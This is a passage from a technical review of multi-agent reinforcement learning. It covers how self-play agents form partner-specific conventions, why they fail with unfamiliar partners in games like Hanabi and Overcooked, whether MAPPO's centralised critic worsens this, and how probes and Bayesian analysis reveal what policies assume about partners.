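Subtracting gives $Q(1)-Q(3)=p-3q$, so action 1 beats the safe action exactly when the partner plays 1 more than three times as often as 2. The same condition holds for action 2 with 1 and 2 swapped.

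| Partner's probabilities of 1, 2, 3 | Value of 1 | Value of 2 | Value of 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.10, 0.02, 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 1.30 | −0.70 | 1 |

An untrained pair that chooses roughly at random should first move towards the safe action, which is worth three times as much as the others. But once the partner always plays 3, all three actions pay 1, and nothing holds the agent at the safe action. If both players use the same probabilities, the score of the pair is

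$$J=1+p^2+q^2-6pq.$$

The score falls to $1-4p^2$ when the pair strays equally towards actions 1 and 2, but it rises to $1+p^2$ when the pair strays towards action 1 alone, and keeps rising as the pair strays further. The safe pair is therefore not a local maximum of the self-play score, even though it is a Nash equilibrium. Forkel and colleagues trained agents on this game with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, and the agents broke the symmetry unless a strong entropy bonus kept their choices random.

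The two best self-play pairs, in which both agents play 1 or both play 2, score 2. An agent from one pair and an agent from the other score −2 together. In a large population split evenly between the two types, random pairings average 0, whereas agents that all played 3 would average 1. Compared with playing 3, self-play therefore scores one point more with the training partner and one point less, on average, with random partners, but its objective counts only the score with the training partner.

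Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, provide a way to separate such gains. They pair the trained and untrained versions of an agent with the trained and untrained versions of its partner, and divide the team's improvement into three parts:

$$J_{11}-J_{00}=(J_{10}-J_{00})+(J_{01}-J_{00})+(J_{11}-J_{10}-J_{01}+J_{00}).$$

The first subscript shows whether the agent has trained (1) or not (0), and the second shows the same for the partner. The right-hand side is the sum of the agent's own gain, the partner's own gain and a gain specific to the pair. Suppose both players of the 3×3 game start at the safe action and end at action 1. Then $J_{00}=J_{10}=J_{01}=1$ and $J_{11}=2$. The agent's and partner's own gains are both 0, so the whole improvement of 1 is specific to the pair.

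In a signalling game that Forkel and colleagues also use, the safe option sacrifices more. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob earns 10 points for the team by guessing which it is, or loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 3 points to show Bob the animal. In self-play, the pair can learn that "on" means cat or that it means dog, and either convention scores 10. If Alice follows one convention and Bob the other, they score −10. Showing the animal always scores 7 and needs no prior agreement.

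The initial weights, luck in early episodes or errors in the critic can decide which convention the policies adopt. A critic that overrates one of two equivalent actions pushes the actor towards it. In two-player Hanabi with IPPO and an entropy coefficient of 0.05, Forkel and colleagues found almost the same self-play scores with $\lambda=0.5$, which relies heavily on the critic, as with $\lambda=0.9$, but the cross-play scores were 7.94 and 24.48 respectively. There were only four seeds, and the lower score has a standard error of 9.60. Cross-play was 20.09 with $\lambda=0$, so relying more on the critic did not consistently lower it.

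The network also affects how closely a policy fits its training partners. In one of Hu and colleagues' Hanabi comparisons, agents with the simplest networks, trained with variants of the Q-learning method SAD, cooperated almost perfectly with agents from other runs. Agents with larger networks developed a wider range of strategies and had lower cross-play scores.

How closely a policy fits its partner also depends on how much the partner affects the reward. Chen and colleagues measure this as the mutual information between an agent's reward and its partner's choice of policy, given the agent's own policy. The measure is zero if changing the partner makes no difference to the reward. Yet agents can affect each other considerably without forming separate conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested self-play driving agents trained with NOMAD across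 five seeds. Cross-play closely matched self-play in every pair of cities. Drivers may have fewer interchangeable options than Hanabi players because they are constrained by roads and lanes, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

### Three ways to fail with a new partner

A low cross-play score means that two agents played badly together, but it does not identify the cause. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an extreme case, in which agents trained to score badly with strangers can learn to recognise an unfamiliar partner and sabotage the game, even when the two sides have similar conventions. Ordinary self-play does not reward sabotage, but its agents can still fail with unfamiliar partners for at least three reasons.

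The simplest explanation for the low score is that the partners' conventions are incompatible, as with the cooks who attach opposite meanings to a plate. Everything cook 2 sees is familiar, and its errors follow a rule. A researcher can test for this by editing cook 2's view so that the counter looks empty when it holds a plate and appears to hold a plate when it is empty. If the clash of conventions is the whole problem, the score should return to its self-play level.

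With more signals, there are more ways to disagree. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis et al., 2026) describes a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob wins a point for guessing the number, loses a point for a wrong guess, and can bail out for 0. There are 24 one-to-one codes matching numbers to signals. If each training run picked a code at random, Bob would understand a stranger's signal a quarter of the time on average. Guessing would lose him an average of half a point a round, so he would do better to bail out.

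Agents can also fail because a new partner leads them into situations that never came up in training. Suppose both cooks use a plate for onion, but the new cook 1 also leaves spare tomatoes on the counter. Cook 2 has never seen a plate and a tomato there together. In the policy gradient, $p(\tau^2)$ multiplies everything cook 2 could learn from a history, so a history with zero probability contributes nothing. The network's behavior in that situation is a by-product of updates for other situations, and cook 2 may stand still or walk in circles. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* similarly calls a strong self-play policy under-specified at many states. To test for this, a researcher could leave cook 2 with its training partner and add a tomato to cook 2's view only. If cook 2 then gets stuck, the unfamiliar view is enough to cause the failure, because the partner's conventions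 have not changed.

The remaining reason is that nothing in training rewarded cook 2 for telling partners apart. Suppose the sign changes after every delivery, and a light shows cook 2 whether the last soup was right. In training, cook 1 used a plate to signal onion but slipped 5% of the time, because its policy was still slightly random. After a wrong soup, cook 2 did best to ignore the mistake, since the next plate would still mean onion with probability 0.95 (again with both soups equally common). If half of all partners used the opposite code and slipped equally often, a wrong soup would make it 95% likely that this partner was one of them, and cook 2 should switch to that code. Self-play trains cook 2 only for the first case, where switching is a mistake.

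van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, describe a closely related weakness. Agents trained together may act on what they expect their partners to do, without reacting to what the partners actually do. A cook might reach for a plate at step 30 because one was always there by then, and carry on with its routine when a slower partner has not yet delivered it.

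A researcher could test whether cook 2 tells partners apart by comparing its errors at the start and end of a long episode. If cook 2 learns about its partner, it should make fewer mistakes as evidence builds up, rather than being as likely to get the tenth soup wrong as the first. The researcher could test this more precisely by showing cook 2 the same current view after different earlier deliveries and checking whether its action probabilities change.

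These failures often occur together. A clash of conventions soon fills the kitchen with wrong soups, which may be an unfamiliar situation for the agent. An agent that could tell partners apart would recover from many such clashes. Training with varied partners gives it a reason to learn to distinguish them, but Ni and colleagues warn that it may still settle on one compromise policy, because that is easier to learn than several strategies and the memory needed to choose among them.

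### More practice with the same partner

At first, a cook in joint training learns skills that help with almost any partner, such as how to pick up an onion and where the pot is. Once the pair has settled on its conventions, further practice mostly makes them more rigid. Suppose both players in the 3×3 game choose action 1 with probability 0.99 and action 2 with probability 0.005. In about 1% of rounds, one chooses action 1 while the other chooses action 2. They lose 2 points each time this happens, which makes action 2 less likely, even though an agent from the opposite convention would need them to choose it. More episodes with the same partner cannot correct this, because they include no partner for whom action 2 is right.

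Luo and Li found that training could make MAPPO agents worse at playing with unfamiliar partners. On a small Overcooked layout, training lowered the agents' average score with ten such partners by 9.8 points, to 3.0. The share of time steps in which the agents and their partners blocked or collided with each other rose by 18 percentage points, to 28%. This could be because they had incompatible habits about who gives way, or because the agents were in positions they had never encountered before. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

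In another condition, the partner learned just as actively, but from episodes in a separate copy of the kitchen, so it never adapted to the agent. The MAPPO agents' scores with unfamiliar partners still fell by 9.2 points. This drop therefore does not seem to require mutual adaptation, and fitting one partner's behaviour may be enough to cause it.

These agents were far from fully trained. Their self-play score was 18.5, less than one soup per episode. The paper gives the training length as 262,160 steps in one place and 92,160 in another. In a separate navigation task, training for eight times as long reversed the ranking of MAPPO and a competing method, so the Overcooked results may not hold for longer runs.

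In a more dramatic example from a longer run, *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) trained two PPO agents against each other in a competitive game and also tested one of them against an opponent that moved at random. That agent's win rate against the random opponent fell from 73.5% after 8,000 episodes to 21.6% after 12,000. The paper attributes the fall to a Nash equilibrium between two narrowly specialised policies. That can't be quite right if the game is symmetric and zero-sum, because an equilibrium strategy would then at least break even on average against any opponent. More likely, the agents kept adapting to each other's latest habits without reaching an equilibrium. The agent still won about half its games against its training partner throughout, so only the matches against an outside opponent revealed the decline.

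## Does the centralised critic make the dependence worse?

MAPPO combines self-play with a centralised critic, and either could make a policy depend on its training partners. IPPO helps to separate the two because its agents also train together, but without a centralised critic, and they still score lower with partners they didn't train with. In the Card Alignment Game, for example, *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reports a gap between self-play and cross-play scores at every entropy coefficient tried. Self-play can therefore produce the dependence without a centralised critic, but adding one might still make it worse. There is no direct theoretical reason to expect this, but the few relevant experiments are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

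### Why the critic is a suspect

A centralised critic can evaluate cook 2's situation using the recipe on the sign and cook 1's actions, neither of which cook 2 can see. The worry is that cook 2 learns to act as if a partner will always supply this information in the usual way.

The published scores are compatible with the centralised critic making the dependence worse, because MAPPO's lead over IPPO in Hanabi grew with team size. But self-play scores cannot show whether the extra points came from better play in general or from more elaborate conventions, which would be useless with an unfamiliar partner.

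A centralised critic may also speed up training. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (2024) trained both algorithms on a cyber-defence task. They performed about equally for the first 200,000 steps, after which MAPPO improved faster. Agents that settle on a convention earlier spend more of a fixed training budget practising it, and more practice with the same partner tends to make a convention more rigid.

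### What the actor receives from the critic

Early work on centralised critics credited them with making coordinated behaviour easier to learn. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested that belief. They compared two versions of a simple actor-critic method. In one, agent $i$'s critic receives only that agent's history $h_i$ and action $a_i$. In the other, the critic receives the histories $h$ and actions $a$ of the whole team. Once both critics have learned the true values,

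$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(h,a)\mid h_i,a_i\big].$$

The local critic averages over what agent $i$ cannot observe, as Sun and colleagues also found for IPPO, so the two critics give the actor the same gradient on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(h,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(h_i,a_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\big].$$

This holds because $\nabla\log\pi_i$ depends only on the agent's own history and action, so averaging $Q$ over everything else first does not change the expected gradient.

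In the plate example, cooking onion after seeing a plate earned an average of 16.4 points. A local critic gives 16.4 every time. A centralised critic that receives the recipe gives 20 when the sign shows onion and 0 when it shows tomato, which also averages 16.4. On average, both critics therefore push cook 2 towards onion equally hard. The partner dependence comes from averaging over cook 1's behaviour, which happens with either critic.

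However, the centralised values are noisier. In this example their standard deviation is 7.7 points, while the local value does not vary. Lyu and colleagues prove that the variance of the policy gradient with a centralised critic is at least as large as with local critics.

Lyu and colleagues' proofs assume that both critics receive histories cut to some finite length, that these histories have a stable long-run distribution, that the actors have the same form in both versions, and that the critics have fully converged for the current policies. They call the last assumption unrealistic, since the policies keep changing and the critics lag behind. They expect local critics to lag more, because local critics' training targets vary with partners' unobserved actions. In practice, a centralised critic should therefore give less biased but noisier updates than a local one.

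The variance result may not apply to MAPPO. Lyu and colleagues multiply the gradient by the critic's value directly, whereas MAPPO relies heavily on the rewards that followed and compares them with the critic's prediction. If the critic's input shows that cook 1 is about to deliver a soup, MAPPO can subtract those expected 20 points, so the extra information reduces noise by keeping cook 2 from getting credit for them.

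In the Climb Game, a centralised critic doesn't help the actors settle on the best pair of actions. Two agents each choose one of three actions. Their shared reward is 11 if both choose action 1, but −30 if one chooses action 1 and the other chooses action 2. With a partner that chooses at random, action 1 has an average reward of −6.3, while action 3 averages 3.7 for one agent and 1.7 for the other. The centralised critic quickly learns that the best pair has a reward of 11, but each actor's update still averages over the partner's choices, so both actors move away from action 1. In 50 runs per method, agents with either a centralised or a decentralised critic settled on action 3, for a reward of 5, while a single controller choosing both actions always found the pair with reward 11.

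Noise might still affect which conventions agents learn. Lyu and colleagues also tested agents on Dec-Tiger, a task in which two agents face two doors, one hiding treasure and the other a tiger. Each agent can listen for unreliable clues before opening a door. They earn 20 if both open the right door and lose 100 if they open different doors. Agents with a centralised critic did worse than those with local critics. They stopped listening and opened an agreed door at the first step. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to noisy updates that made careful coordination too risky.

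That strategy is a pure convention, so if agents in two training runs had learned to choose different doors, a mixed pair would lose 100 points every time. This is the clearest way a centralised critic could make agents more dependent on their partners, but the experiment measured only scores with training partners. It also used a simpler algorithm than PPO, without the clipping that steadies PPO's updates. In most of the other tasks, including SMAC, the two critics performed about equally well.

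### A critic that receives the state but not the history

Many centralised critics receive the simulator's description of the current state but no record of what the agents have observed. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) shows that the equal-gradient result fails for these critics, because they can give a biased gradient and the bias has no upper limit. A critic that receives both the state and the agents' histories still gives the right gradient on average, but with even more variance.

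Agents act on what they remember, but the state does not include their memories. Suppose cook 1 puts out a plate for one step and then removes it. Cook 2 will cook the right soup and earn 20 points if it looks, but will have to guess and earn 10 on average if it doesn't. Once the plate is gone, the kitchen is in the same state whether or not cook 2 looked, so a critic that receives only the state gives both cases the same value, which is 15 if cook 2 looks half the time. Ignoring discounting, looking should have an advantage of +5, but a one-step estimate gives it 0.

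MAPPO recovers part of the difference because its advantage estimates include later errors. If cook 2's choice of ingredient shows ten steps later whether it knew the recipe, the correction has a weight of $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.6. The action of looking then gets an advantage of about 3 points. MAPPO's critic also often receives the agent's current observation and may have a recurrent layer, which restores some of the history. The bias in MAPPO is therefore probably smaller than in one-step methods.

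Any remaining bias could worsen partner dependence. A critic that undervalues information gathering could discourage an agent from watching its partner, which it needs to do to adapt to a new one. But self-play already gives agents little reason to check their partner's conventions, and a better critic would not change that. The 2024 paper found no significant performance gaps between critics on most common benchmark tasks, and notes that agents can observe most of the relevant information in many of them.

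### Tests with unfamiliar partners

A limited literature search found no well-powered experiment that changes only the critic and then tests the agents with unfamiliar partners. The most direct attempts are two bachelor's theses from TU Delft, both on the original Overcooked.

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning using Centralized Critics in Collaborative Environments*, Mija (2022) trained PPO and a version of MAPPO in self-play on three layouts, with three random seeds each. The trained agents then played 100 games of 400 steps with an unfamiliar partner, a network trained to imitate recorded human play.

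| Layout | PPO levelled off after | MAPPO levelled off after | Slightly better with the human model |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Cramped Room | 0.75 million steps | 0.5 million steps | MAPPO |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 1.2 million steps | 0.6 million steps | PPO |
| Coordination Ring | 2 million steps | 1 million steps | MAPPO |

Both algorithms scored much lower with the human model than in self-play, and the differences between the two algorithms were small. On each layout, the algorithm that did better with the human model had also done better in self-play, which suggests that it was more skilled in general. MAPPO's faster training may have had little to do with the critic, because the policy networks also differed. MAPPO's had two layers of 256 units, while PPO's had three layers of 64.

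*Getting AI to Cooperate* (Groenendijk, 2023) repeated the comparison on four layouts and also found similar results overall. On Coordination Ring, MAPPO's best self-play score was about 35 points higher than PPO's, but when the partner was an imitation of human play, MAPPO's lead disappeared after about 200 training iterations. A critic that helped agents fit their training partner more closely would produce this pattern. It could also be due to chance, because each pairing played only three games and Groenendijk does not report how many times each algorithm was trained.

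The original Overcooked is also poorly suited to detecting an effect, because both cooks can see the whole kitchen. Groenendijk points out that the only extra information the centralised critic had was the partner's current action.

Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) provide a better comparison in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, although they were studying something else. They trained five teams with each of several algorithms and mixed the teams in SMAC, where each unit sees only part of the battle. In a battle with ten allied units, between one and nine came from one team and the rest from another. The table shows average returns, out of a maximum of 20, with 95% confidence intervals. IQL, like QMIX, is a form of Q-learning.

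| Unfamiliar teammates | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained with QMIX | 18.19 ± 0.31 | 18.61 ± 0.37 |
| Trained with IQL | 16.61 ± 0.55 | 16.21 ± 0.69 |

MAPPO scored about 0.4 points more than IPPO with one group and 0.4 less with the other, and the intervals overlap in both cases. This is evidence against a large effect of the critic in this battle, but the test isn't matched, because Wang and colleagues tuned the algorithms separately, with a clipping limit of 0.1 for IPPO and 0.05 for MAPPO.

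Agents trained with a local critic do not always perform much worse with new teammates. According to *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), IPPO agents, which have local critics, coped with new teammates in the HeMAC environment about as well as agents that had trained with rotating partners. The study had no MAPPO group, so it can't show whether a centralised critic would have changed this result, but it does suggest that the task can matter more than the algorithm.

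### Shared weights and agent identifiers

Comparisons of MAPPO with IPPO do not cleanly separate centralised from independent training. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) also classes IPPO as a centralised method when its agents share weights, because one network then learns from every agent's data. Shared weights could also create dependence, because an agent that always plays with a copy of itself never meets a partner that reacts differently than it would. But a shared network that plays both seats learns both to send and to read signals, which might make it more flexible.

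Researchers often give a shared network an identifier, a number showing which agent it is controlling. In the taxi game from the previous section, identical taxis could only choose between home and work by coin toss, which scores 1.5 on average with any partner. With identifiers, the network can send taxi 1 home and taxi 2 to work, for a score of 2.

Another training run may assign the roles the other way round. If each arrangement arises in half of all runs, a mixed pair scores 2 half the time and 1 otherwise, which averages 1.5. Adding the identifiers therefore creates a gap of 0.5 points between self-play and mixed pairs, without any change to the critic. The gap here comes entirely from better self-play, because the average score with strangers is the same as before.

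Wang and colleagues used shared weights and identifiers for both IPPO and MAPPO, so these design choices cannot explain a difference between the two columns of their table. The choices could still contribute to the losses common to both algorithms.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would train six kinds of team, combining either local or centralised critics with separate networks, shared weights without agent identifiers, or shared weights with them. The actors, entropy coefficient, clipping and tuning effort would be the same throughout. The task would have to hide useful information from each agent, as OvercookedV2 and Hanabi do.

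The agents would then play with partners from other runs and with a shared pool of partners that none of the six methods had produced. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong et al., 2025) offers much of what this would need. It simulates robots that help people with tasks such as eating and washing, and it includes both IPPO and MAPPO, along with 630 trained human-like partners per task. These partners vary in their preferences and disabilities, and some can be held out for testing.

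The number of training runs matters more than the number of games. If runs vary with standard deviation $\sigma$ in their average score with the pool, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ between two critics, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs per critic. With a standard deviation of 40 points and a difference of 20, or one soup, that is 63 runs. With three runs per critic, as in Mija's thesis, the difference would have to be more than 90 points.

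Researchers should compare teams trained with a centralised critic to teams trained without one, once after equal training and once at equal self-play scores. If the agents with a centralised critic did worse with unfamiliar partners in both comparisons, the critic would be making them more dependent on their training partners. If they did worse only after equal training, the more likely cause would be that they had learned faster and spent longer practising their conventions.

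## What does a trained policy know about its partner?

A MAPPO network has no component where a researcher could look up what the policy assumes about its partner. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the interaction so far and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action or current goal. An explicit model makes this prediction separately from the choice of action. For example, Ni and colleagues trained a network for Overcooked to output the probability that the partner intends to pick up an onion, using the correct answers as training labels.

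An implicit model encodes something about another agent without separately predicting what that agent will do. Albrecht and Stone give the example of a program that chooses among several ready-made strategies, each of which encodes something about the opponent it works best against. They also count agents that treat others as part of the environment's dynamics, as a cook does when it learns with a fixed partner.

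Explicit models are easier to inspect, and different planning methods can use the same one. Implicit models may let an agent combine prediction and planning more naturally. But researchers have to change the partner and watch what the agent does, or examine the activity inside its network, to find out what an implicit model contains.

### What a hint means depends on who gives it

Suppose a Hanabi player holds a card that is playable with probability 0.3, given everything the rules reveal about it. If the player plays it and it fits none of the stacks, the team loses one of its three lives. The player's training partner hints at such a card 90% of the time if it is playable and 10% of the time if it isn't. After a hint, Bayes' rule gives

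$$P(\text{playable}\mid\text{hint})=\frac{0.9\times0.3}{0.9\times0.3+0.1\times0.7}=\frac{0.27}{0.34}\approx0.79.$$

The 0.3 comes from the deck and the visible cards, but the 0.9 and 0.1 come from the training partner's policy. If a new partner has a different policy, the same hint means something else. The table shows results for 100 such cards with three partners. The second hints at half the cards at random, and the third reverses the training partner's convention.

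| Partner | Cards hinted | Playable among them | True probability after a hint | Probability the player acts on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training partner | 34 | 27 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Uninformative partner | 50 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Reversed convention | 66 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.79 |

A player with a fixed partner assumption behaves the same way in all three rows. If it plays every hinted card, it makes 7 mistakes with its training partner and 63 with the partner who reverses the convention. Part of the increase comes from the reversed convention producing nearly twice as many hints. The player also leaves unhinted cards alone, which is right with the training partner, where such a card is playable with probability 0.05, but usually wrong with the reversed convention, where that probability is 0.79.

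The network doesn't have to calculate any of these numbers, because training only makes successful actions more likely. A belief of 0.79 would be correct in training, but we can't recover it from the player's behaviour alone. If a successful play gained one point and a failed one lost one, any belief above 0.5 would lead to the same choice.

An online partner estimate would allow the player to change its mind. Let $w$ be the probability that the partner follows the training convention, and suppose the only alternative is the reversed one. Then

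$$P(\text{playable}\mid\text{hint})=\frac{0.27w+0.03(1-w)}{0.34w+0.66(1-w)}.$$

If $w=0.5$, the first hint leaves the probability that the card is playable at 0.30. If the player plays the card anyway and it fails, $w$ falls to 0.1, because a hint followed by a failed play has probability 0.07 under the training convention and 0.63 under the reversed one. After the next hint, a similar card is then playable with probability 0.09. If the first card had succeeded, $w$ would have risen to 0.9 and that probability would have been 0.66.

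The fixed assumption corresponds to $w=1$. Bayes' rule cannot move a probability away from 1, so the player would attribute every failure to the training partner's occasional mistakes.

Even when $w$ stays at 1, a recurrent policy can store a lot of information about what its partner has seen and done. Finding this information in the network's memory therefore doesn't prove that the agent can adapt to unfamiliar partners.

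### Evidence from MAPPO and an older relative

Some of the earliest evidence comes from MADDPG, an older algorithm that also uses centralised critics. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents on MPE's navigation task, in which the team must cover three landmarks. The agents developed favourite landmarks. In one training run, agent 3 went to landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three.

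Matiisen and colleagues then replaced agent 3's teammates with two scripted agents, each of which always went straight to its own fixed landmark. When the scripted agents left landmark 3 free, the team covered all the landmarks in 78% of episodes. When they left landmark 2 free, it did so in only 2%. Agent 3 could see the positions of its teammates and of every landmark, so it had the information it needed to go elsewhere, but it behaved as if the others would always leave landmark 3 for it.

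Matiisen and colleagues discouraged such assumptions by randomising the order of the agents in each episode, which changed where each teammate's data appeared in an agent's observation. They then trained a linear classifier to predict a teammate's final landmark from the activity in an agent's first hidden layer. The classifier was right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It did worse when given the raw observation, so the network had made the teammate's destination easier to decode.

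These networks had no memory, so the decoder had not found an estimate of the partner that the network updated during play. Decoder accuracy can also mislead. For the original agents, the decoder could predict agent 3's destination almost perfectly by always answering "landmark 3", even if the network contained no information about agent 3.

More recent evidence covers MAPPO itself. Besides comparing scores with and without memory, Tessera and colleagues measured how strongly the actions of IPPO and MAPPO agents depend on what happened earlier. If $O$ is an agent's current observation, $H$ its memory and $A$ its action, their measure is the conditional mutual information

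$$I(H;A\mid O).$$

Conditional mutual information measures how much knowing an agent's memory reduces uncertainty about its action when its observation is already known. Each value was recalculated after shuffling each agent's actions within an episode, to check that it was not just noise. The original value was higher in all 37 scenarios, although memory had improved scores in only 16, so trained policies often carry information about the past that doesn't help them score.

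The count of 37 covers both IPPO and MAPPO, but Tessera and colleagues also report a case study of recurrent MAPPO alone on three MPE tasks. They measured how much one agent's past helps predict another agent's next action, beyond what the second agent's own past predicts. In a task where a speaker guides a listener through a narrow message channel, the first agent's past accounted for more than 15% of the uncertainty that remained after considering the second agent's own past. The figure was about 12% in the navigation task and stayed low in a third task, where the agents received the relevant information at every step. How much MAPPO agents learn to use information from their partners seems to depend heavily on what the environment hides from them.

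A measure like this can't distinguish a model of the partner from a simple reaction. If a teammate moves into an agent's path and the agent steps aside, the teammate's past behavior helps predict the agent's action, but the agent would have done the same for a rolling ball. Tessera and colleagues also measured agents only with the partners they had trained with, so the results can't show whether the agents would interpret a new partner differently.

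Another of their measures estimates how much an agent's history and current observation reveal about its partner's action, beyond what the partner's own history and observation reveal. The true value is zero when the partner's full history is taken into account, because a decentralised agent chooses its action using only its own history, its observation and some independent randomness. The estimate was above the noise level in 1 of 5 layouts of the original Overcooked and in 9 of 11 layouts of OvercookedV2, and these positive results must come from incomplete summaries of the history or from errors in the estimator. They may still reflect the fact that OvercookedV2 hides more from each cook, but they don't measure what one cook knows about the other.

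Researchers can learn more by taking information away from a trained agent. *Learning Translations* (2024) used MAPPO to train teams of three agents in a gridworld, then tested them with messages blocked and, separately, with shared information blocked. The teams scored about the same in both tests. Blocking messages can show whether a team relies on them, but not what the receiver assumes about the sender. To test that assumption, a researcher would have to keep the messages but change what they mean.

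### Agents that had a reason to tell partners apart

The most detailed evidence that a policy estimates its partner's behaviour during play comes from agents trained with PPO alongside frozen partners, not from MAPPO. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained one recurrent agent at a time to play Overcooked with partners who differed in speed. The agent's network had a GRU, like many MAPPO policies, but neither the network nor the training objective included anything specifically for modelling partners.

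Each partner could put ingredients in the pot or serve the soup, and had a separate speed for each job. For example, a partner might be able to act at every step when cooking but only every ninth step when serving. The agent had an unusual action that let it choose its partner's job, so it had a good reason to find out what each partner was good at.

Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with a feed-forward agent, which had no memory, and a recurrent agent trained with only one partner. On five small layouts, the agent trained with varied partners earned more reward than either and was better at assigning partners to the job they did faster. The test partners came from a different set of speeds, although two of the five had also appeared in training. For each layout, the researchers trained five agents of each type and kept the one with the highest return, so the results may not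 be typical.

To look for the partner's speeds in the agent's memory, they then trained linear probes, simple classifiers like the decoder in the navigation experiment. The probes predicted each speed from the GRU's hidden state, averaged from the start of the episode up to a given time. At the first step, they did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose during the episode, as expected if the agent's memory was accumulating evidence about the partner. The probes were trained and tested on different episodes with the same partners, so high accuracy doesn't show that the agents stored speed in a form that carries over to new partners.

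Probe accuracy also rose for two control agents, one trained with a single partner and the other trained with the full range of partners but unable to choose their jobs. The probes worked best on the main agent and worst on the second control. Training with varied partners was apparently not enough to produce a detailed estimate of the partner, because the agent also needed a way to use that estimate. Similarly, Mon-Williams and colleagues found that when they made the agent itself faster, it settled on a policy that did not depend on its partner's abilities.

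The result for the agent without control may have a simpler explanation. Its partners changed jobs halfway through, so the probes would have had less evidence about the second job early on. That could have lowered the probes' accuracy even if the agent's memory had recorded everything it saw.

Another experiment tested whether the agent could adapt during an episode. In training, the partner changed at a random point in half of the episodes. In every test episode, the partner changed at step 300 from one who was fast at cooking and slow at serving to one with the opposite abilities. Soup production fell after the change and then recovered on all three layouts tested. The agent mostly assigned the first partner to cooking and the second to serving. After the change, its hidden states also moved towards those recorded in episodes with the second type of partner throughout.

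The last experiment used "blind" agents, which could see only their own square, the direction they were facing and whatever they were holding. Their partners only prepared ingredients, and ranged from reliable cooks to ones that moved entirely at random. The recurrent agent that trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for the one that trained with a single partner and 1.08 for the agent without memory.

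Mon-Williams and colleagues interpret this result as partner modelling by agents that cannot see their partners. Memory and varied training improved the scores, but the researchers report no probe results for these agents. An agent could also have done well by learning one cautious routine that worked with both good and bad cooks, such as returning to the pot regularly and doing whatever was still needed. Following that routine would require memory, but not an estimate of the partner's ability.

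### Does the agent use what a probe can find?

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information about the partner, but not that the agent uses this information to choose actions. Even for the agent trained with one partner, a probe could partly recover other partners' speeds from the hidden states, although nothing in training had required the agent to distinguish them. This could happen because a slow partner leaves the pot empty for longer, so hidden states that encode the recent state of the pot also contain some information about the partner's speed.

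A researcher could test whether the agent uses this information by changing it. Suppose one episode has a partner who is fast at cooking, and another has one who is fast at serving. At step 200, the researcher could replace the agent's hidden state in the second episode with the one from the first, leaving the kitchen unchanged. If the agent then assigned its partner to cooking, the transferred hidden state would have to contain some of the information it used to choose the job.

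But a hidden state contains more than an estimate of the partner, so swapping all of it might disrupt the agent's behavior for other reasons. A more careful test would change only the part that the probe uses and compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a related experiment, though they did not alter hidden states themselves. An agent would start an episode with its final memory from an earlier one. If the estimate is useful and the partner is the same, the agent should adapt faster than it would from an empty memory.

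The distinction between storing and using information matters for MAPPO because self-play resembles the single-partner condition. A probe might well find information about an unfamiliar partner in a MAPPO policy's memory, even though self-play would not have trained the policy to use it.

### Measuring how much players read into a hint

In Hanabi, researchers can look for an implicit partner model without opening the network. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, compare how often a player's cards fail with how often they should fail if hints had only their literal meaning. For each play $i$, a program uses the hints and the visible cards to calculate the exact probability $\hat p_i$ that the card will fail. The outcome $y_i$ is 1 if the card does fail and 0 if it doesn't. Over $N$ plays, the convention gap is

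$$\text{gap}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i.$$

In one of their examples, hints have shown that a card is red or blue and that its rank is between 2 and 5. The stacks need a red 2 or a blue 4. Three of the eight cards it could still be are playable, so $\hat p$ is 3/8. The gap is positive if players succeed with such cards more often than that.

The gap depends on the pair of players. In the invented example above, the literal failure probability is 70% with every partner. With the training partner, 7 of the 34 hinted cards fail, or about 21%, so the gap is about 49 percentage points. The gap is zero with the uninformative partner and about −25 points with the partner that reverses the convention.

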